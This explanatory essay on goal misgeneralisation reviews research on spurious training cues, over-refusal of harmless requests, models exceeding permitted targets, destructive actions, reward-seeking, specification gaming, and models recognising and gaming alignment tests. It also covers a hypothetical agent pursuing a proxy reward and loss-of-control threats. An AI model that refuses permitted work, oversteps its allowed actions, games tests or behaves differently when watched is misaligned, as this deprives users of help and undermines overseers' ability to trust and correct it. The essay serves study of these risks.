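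The researchers expect the search to improve as AI systems do, because a more capable system would also make a more capable adversary, better at finding or constructing rare situations with high regret. This is an advantage over methods that rely on people to think of every cue. But a more capable adversary still searches the same space, and the minimax theorem gives no guarantee outside it. Nor does a better search supply a reward for situations that nobody knows how to score. A designer can list nearly everything that might vary in a maze. The list is much harder to write for an agent that handles a company's correspondence, because the situation that separates the intended goal from the proxy may depend on a law, a customer or a piece of software that does not exist yet.

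## The argument for danger, premise by premise

The case for treating goal misgeneralisation as a serious danger in capable agents has six premises:

1. Rich training data contain cues that go along with the intended goal.
2. Distinguishing cases are too rare in training to penalise a system for following a cue.
3. Learners often settle on the cue.
4. When conditions change, the system keeps its skill but pursues the proxy goal.
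5. Deployment breaks the correlation between the cue and the intended goal.
6. Checks before deployment miss the problem.

If all six premises hold, a capable system may competently pursue the wrong goal, and a more capable one can do more harm. Ngo et al. and Bengio et al. both defend arguments of this kind. As a rule of thumb, Ngo et al. suggest that a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. They describe three ways a wrong goal could correlate with reward, and spurious correlations are only one. The others are consistent mistakes in the reward and a fixation on the mechanism that delivers it, so refuting the six premises would not remove every reason to worry about misaligned goals.

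An argument with six premises is less certain than any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has a 70% chance of holding for a given cue if the ones before it hold. All six then hold for that cue about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). But training data contain many cues, and the argument needs only one for which all six premises hold. With 20 independent cues, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%. Showing that a particular cue is harmless therefore changes little. Real cues are not independent, though, because whatever protects a model from one may protect it from others, and a protection that worked against all cues would defeat the argument.

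### Cues that nobody planted

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers planted the cue, and often made it match the intended feature in every training case. Real cues correlate less strongly with the intended feature, and a critic can object that a large, varied data set will weaken the correlation further.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, searched for cues that nobody had planted. Post-training is the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. Its data come from many separate collections, which differ in purpose, wording and layout. Murray and colleagues traced failures to their causes in Tülu 3, a family of language models whose training data are public. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in its data, and 85% of them are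 in one collection of coding problems.

Another cue was LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. It appears in 23% of the prompts in one maths collection and 0.07% of prompts in the others. In that collection, 65% of the answers use a Python library for algebra, which Tülu 3 cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX to maths problems without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it made up the library's output and was often wrong.

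Imperfect cues can therefore matter. The objection still has some force, though, because in the experiment on needless web searches, a tag that accompanied factual questions only 70% of the time had no effect. And writing code too readily is a habit, which is much less than a goal.

For goals, the best candidate is acquiring resources. Ngo and colleagues suggest that because many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, training on them could consistently reinforce this as a goal. Varied training weakens cues specific to one task, but not cues that nearly all tasks share. No experiment has yet established that ordinary training produces this goal.

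### Counterexamples in the pretraining text

A language model has read a large part of the internet before post-training begins. The critic can say that this text already contains plenty of cases where the spurious correlations fail, such as long answers that are bad and confident claims that are false.

Tülu 3's treatment of inventions is evidence against this. Its training data include about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of them ask about false inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response is to reject the question. The trained model also rejected questions about real inventions, denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, although the pretraining text had presumably mentioned his invention many times. Similarly, when Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it said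 this was incorrect and gave the correct answer as 5+8=13.

Both models knew the fact, but the shortcut concerned when to contradict a user. Pretraining can teach a model the fact without ever scoring that decision. A case that distinguishes the intended goal from the shortcut helps only if training scores the behaviour at issue, so there are fewer useful cases than the size of the pretraining data suggests.

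Such failures are often easy to repair once someone has noticed them. Murray and colleagues reduced the false denials either by removing the prompts about false inventions or by adding prompts about true ones, with correct answers. Developers may not even need to find every cue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 spurious patterns in questions about pictures and tested 15 large models, and even the best often relied on these patterns. The paper also reports that fine-tuning on artificial counterexamples helped with patterns absent from that training, though it somewhat reduced overall performance.

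Murray and colleagues also found that the failures became rarer when other text came before the prompt, or when they included the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Tests with short, isolated prompts therefore probably overstate how often users would encounter these failures.

Counterexamples are easy to collect when anyone can look up the right answer, but scarce when nobody can score the outcome or the situation is too dangerous to stage. The theorem on rare distinguishing cases applies most strongly in those last two situations.

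### Does scale reduce reliance on cues?

The experiments and theorems covered earlier mostly concern small networks, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 on larger ones is mixed. The versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters share the same fine-tuning data. All three followed the cues, the smallest most consistently, but Murray and colleagues saw no clear trend with size. Later reinforcement learning strengthened some of the learned associations and weakened others, but generally did not remove them.

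*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared three sizes of Llama model. On one instruction-following task with DPO, raising the cue's correlation from 10% to 90% lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.4% to 38.2% and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 37.4% to 35.8%. The largest model lost the most accuracy of the three, though it was still the most accurate. With a different fine-tuning method, the smallest model did best at 90% correlation.

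*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested reward models that judge answers about images and could take a shortcut by using only the text or only the image. Models with 8 billion parameters were more accurate overall than those with 2 or 4 billion, but all three sizes did poorly on one difficult change of data source. A correction for the shortcut helped the largest model most, by 10.4 points compared with 6.4 for the smallest.

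Researchers usually cannot see the training data of commercial models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on links between sentence structure and subject matter, but it calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative for this reason. Murray and colleagues avoided the problem by searching for bad behaviour directly. A program generated prompts, another model scored the responses, and the program focused on the kinds of prompt that had produced the worst responses. The table gives the share of the 75 final results that counted as failures for three Claude models, from smallest to largest.

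| Behaviour in the wrong context | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code nobody needed | 28% | 15% | 32% |
| Analysis that ignored the user's other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% |
| Contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% |

The program was looking for failures, so these rates don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Opus was much better at not contradicting or refusing users, but no better at avoiding needless code. The three models also differ in ways other than size. Overall, the evidence suggests that scale makes models more accurate but doesn't reliably stop them from relying on cues.

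### Understanding what the developers meant

The most important objection, which applies to every cue, is that a large language model has read a great deal about what people want, so it should understand that its developers meant it to be helpful and honest, and should adopt that goal.

Ngo and colleagues reply that an optimisation algorithm selects a model's goals, rather than the model itself. The algorithm favours goals that give low training loss and fit the learner's inductive bias, such as simple goals. A model can understand the intended goal and use that understanding to pursue a different one. There is some evidence of this gap between understanding and behaviour in deployed systems. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to accomplish a user's task. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it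 was aware the actions were transgressive while it took them.

But the reply proves less than it may seem to, because if networks tend to learn whatever they can extract easily, a model that already represents the intended goal well should learn it more readily. Developers' own results fit this. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was less well aligned than the company's more capable recent models. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

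But better understanding also makes some proxy goals easier to learn. A model that can work out what a grader will approve of can pursue that approval, which earns high reward on almost every task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared a model at earlier and later stages of reinforcement learning and concluded that reward-seeking most plausibly increases with such training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reasoning training. On average, the training raised the rate at which models exploited flaws in a task on all but one evaluation, although the test environments differed from those used in training. Flawed rewards may explain some of this, and that would be a different failure from goal misgeneralisation. The results are still evidence against the hope that understanding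 alone determines which goal a model learns.

### Identical questions with different labels

The game agents that ran past the coin still dodged their enemies, which is good evidence that skill can survive a shift when the intended aim does not. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (July 2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues separated skill from aim more cleanly in language models. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of the same multiple-choice questions, so a change in skill could not explain a difference in behaviour between the labels.

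Researchers first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, on examples of two invented characters. Alice answers questions with label A correctly and refuses those with label B, and Bob does the reverse. The model then answered as each character about half the time. Next, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding each correct answer. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions with label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on the same questions with label B. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect. The original model had scored about 0.65, so when answering as Alice, the trained model had most of its original ability.

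The researchers make clear that they built the failure in. Their experiment shows that a correct reward can select a policy that fails elsewhere, but it gives no estimate of how often ordinary training creates such policies. The pattern also appeared in three other models, one with 27 billion parameters, and when the researchers replaced the artificial labels with two different question sets.

A simple model explains the selection. Treat the language model as a mixture of fixed policies and let training change only their shares. If policy *i* has share *w*<sub>i</sub> and earns an average reward *r*<sub>i</sub> in training, the mixture earns

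$$\bar{R} = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

Training increases the shares of the policies that earn the most reward and shrinks all the others towards zero. With label A, Alice earns reward and Bob earns none.

The mixture contained no policy that answered under both labels. Such a policy would have earned as much as Alice from label A. For two policies that both earn the highest reward *r*\*, the model gives

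$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_1}{w_2} = (w_1 - w_2)(r^{*} - \bar{R})$$

The policy that starts with the larger share therefore extends its lead. Whether training on label A also produces good answers under label B depends on whether the general policy started with a larger share than Alice. In an ordinary language model, the general policy would almost certainly start with the larger share, because few people write text in which someone answers or refuses according to an arbitrary label.

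The formula also shows how a small accidental lead can grow into a firm preference. A proxy goal that depends on the random seed is therefore hard to forecast, but it can still be steady within one agent. Among the 512 maze agents trained to reach a white line, the one outlier pursued its unusual target strongly and capably, and most agents in Brown and Young's experiments chose between objects consistently enough to predict. Developers often run many copies of a single trained model, and all the copies would share its accidental goal. The objection that seed-dependent goals are too erratic to count as goals does hold for agents without a clear preference, and the maze experiments also produced several of these.

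### The training situation as a cue

The premise that deployment breaks the correlation is doubtful for many cues, because many correlations will continue to hold in use, and those that break slowly leave time for further training. The premise is much more plausible for one cue, the training or test situation itself.

A policy might do what its developers want only when its situation looks like training or a test. In training, it would earn exactly as much reward as a policy that always does what they want. The developers can't expose it by adding a case that distinguishes the two policies, because any case they add to training becomes a training situation. The correlation between the policy's behaviour and what the developers want then fails as soon as the system is in use and can tell that it is not being trained or tested.

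A model has to infer the situation from what it can observe, such as tidy wording, invented names or dates. Ngo and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether news articles could have been part of its pretraining data, and it sorted them with 100% accuracy. When they removed the explicit dates, GPT-4 still used clues in the text, such as a person having a different job from the one they held when the pretraining data ended.

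Barzdukas and colleagues used dates as labels to examine the common proposal to keep retraining a model on recent cases from deployment. They built a model from three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. At first the model mostly followed the 2024 policy. After reinforcement learning on questions from 2025 it followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, and after training on 2026 it followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. It never answered a question from 2027. None of the three policies answered such questions, so shifting weight between them could not have made the model answer. The experiment illustrates how each update might fix the last failure and leave the next one in place, if a model already has policies of this form.

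Simplicity bias is a reason to doubt that a policy would learn to behave well only in tests. Ngo and colleagues suggest that "follow instructions" may be a simpler goal than "follow instructions in English". By the same reasoning, behaving well should be a simpler goal than behaving well only in tests, and a policy should learn the simpler goal if nothing in training favours the exception.

Training can favour models that are cautious only when a scenario looks artificial. Suppose developers reward caution in artificial safety scenarios and reward finishing the job everywhere else. The signs of an artificial scenario then predict when caution is rewarded, and a model can learn to rely on them. Barzdukas and colleagues cite a 2025 post by Greenblatt and Pan, which argues that training on alignment tests seems to have caused Claude Sonnet 4.5 to game such tests. A model can learn this behaviour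 without planning to deceive anyone. Deceptive alignment would give a model a stronger reason to behave well in training, but it also requires a long-term goal and an understanding of how training might change that goal.

Developers can make the cue less informative by making their tests more like real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, measured how readily models recognise a test, using records of the institute's own work with a coding assistant as a comparison. The study separates awareness caused by the test environment, which designers can make more realistic, from awareness caused by the task. The second kind may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models, so a sufficiently informed model could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test.

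The cue may be even harder to disguise from larger models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' ability to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts rises with size, following a power law across four model families. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that, among small models, the clues also shift from format to context as size increases. Developers can easily vary a prompt's format, but giving it a convincing context takes much more work.

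### Checks that a model can recognise

Ordinary test scores cannot reveal whether a model relies on signs that it is being tested, because those signs are present in every test. A check has to look for whether the model recognises tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models. In every model, the classifier could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, where guessing gives 0.5. This is modest evidence of recognition, because the two kinds of prompt may also differ in topic or style. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

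A model's written output does not reliably show what it has recognised. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed significant rates of test awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which it did not always put into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal activity indicated awareness in 6.8% of turns in behavioural tests, but the model mentioned it in only 1.1%. Another 9.4% of turns were unclear. Anthropic considered the rate low and, based on this and other evidence, judged its understanding of the model to be reasonably comprehensive.

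*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise treats a model's written remarks about being tested as a useful warning sign whose absence proves little. It found that, except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Beam remarked on being tested about as often as it did on ordinary deployment prompts, which is mildly reassuring about how realistic the tests were.

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. Anthropic examined this in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with test awareness. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, while results on other tests changed little. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the finding in *Claude Opus 4.6* and discusses a milder interpretation, that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse.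 If so, it would also wonder this with real users. He thinks this should not be hard to test.

GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its permitted target, but it too may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on test awareness. This result is good news about the tested situations, but how far it extends to others depends on whether Astra could tell the two apart.

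Developers have checks that don't rely on staged tests, such as monitoring a system in use and comparing its behaviour with its test results. These can detect a cue that separates tests from use, but only once the system is deployed. That may be soon enough for a chatbot that gives odd answers but too late for an agent that can take irreversible actions.

### Better planning towards the wrong goal

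Ngo and colleagues warn that better predictions can make a policy with biased reward estimates behave worse. Suppose a shop's purchasing agent earned one point in training for each order it filled. Every order also brought in £400, so the agent could not tell how much of the reward to credit to the money. It learned to estimate 0.8 points per order plus 0.5 points per £1,000, which adds up to exactly one point for a £400 order.

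The agent now has to choose between filling ten orders and selling all its stock to a wholesaler for £30,000. A poor predictor estimates that the sale will raise only £6,000.

| Plan | Estimate with poor predictions | Estimate with good predictions | Points under the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill ten orders | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sell the stock to a wholesaler | 3 | 15 | 0 |

The agent with poor predictions fills the orders, and the one with good predictions fills none. The wholesaler was available throughout, and only the agent's ability to see the opportunity changed. Greater capability can therefore act as a distribution shift, because it leads the agent to plans that it never considered in training. Bengio and colleagues make the same point through Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Optimising a proxy improves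 the real objective at first, but with enough optimisation it stops doing so.

Bengio and colleagues add that capability raises both the probability and the severity of losing control. A system needs skills such as hacking or deception to escape human control, and other abilities, such as designing bioweapons or controlling robots, increase the damage it could then do. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with a Critical level of cyber capability, and strengthened its protections as a result. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this level means that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A proxy goal could do far more damage in such a system than in a mouse that looks for cheese.

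Some object that more capable models have recently scored as better aligned, but this affects only the probability of failure. Expected harm is that probability multiplied by the severity of the failure. If a new model is ten times less likely to pursue a wrong goal but could do a hundred times as much damage, expected harm is ten times higher. Nobody knows how probability and severity are changing, and the measured improvement comes from tests that models may recognise as tests.

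A system may also learn several goals at once, and Ngo and colleagues allow that good ones could restrain bad ones. But they worry that a capable system will find bad strategies that the good goals don't rule out. For example, a policy that has learned to be honest and to make as much money as possible may have a notion of honesty that differs slightly from ours. The more money-making strategies it can invent, the more likely it is that one of them fits its notion of honesty but not ours.

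Limiting what a system may do reduces the harm it can cause, whichever goal it has learned. If the purchasing agent needed a person's approval to sell stock in bulk, its better predictions would do no damage unless it could get that approval. This safeguard is weaker if training has rewarded reports that merely look like success, because the person deciding may have little besides the agent's reports to rely on.
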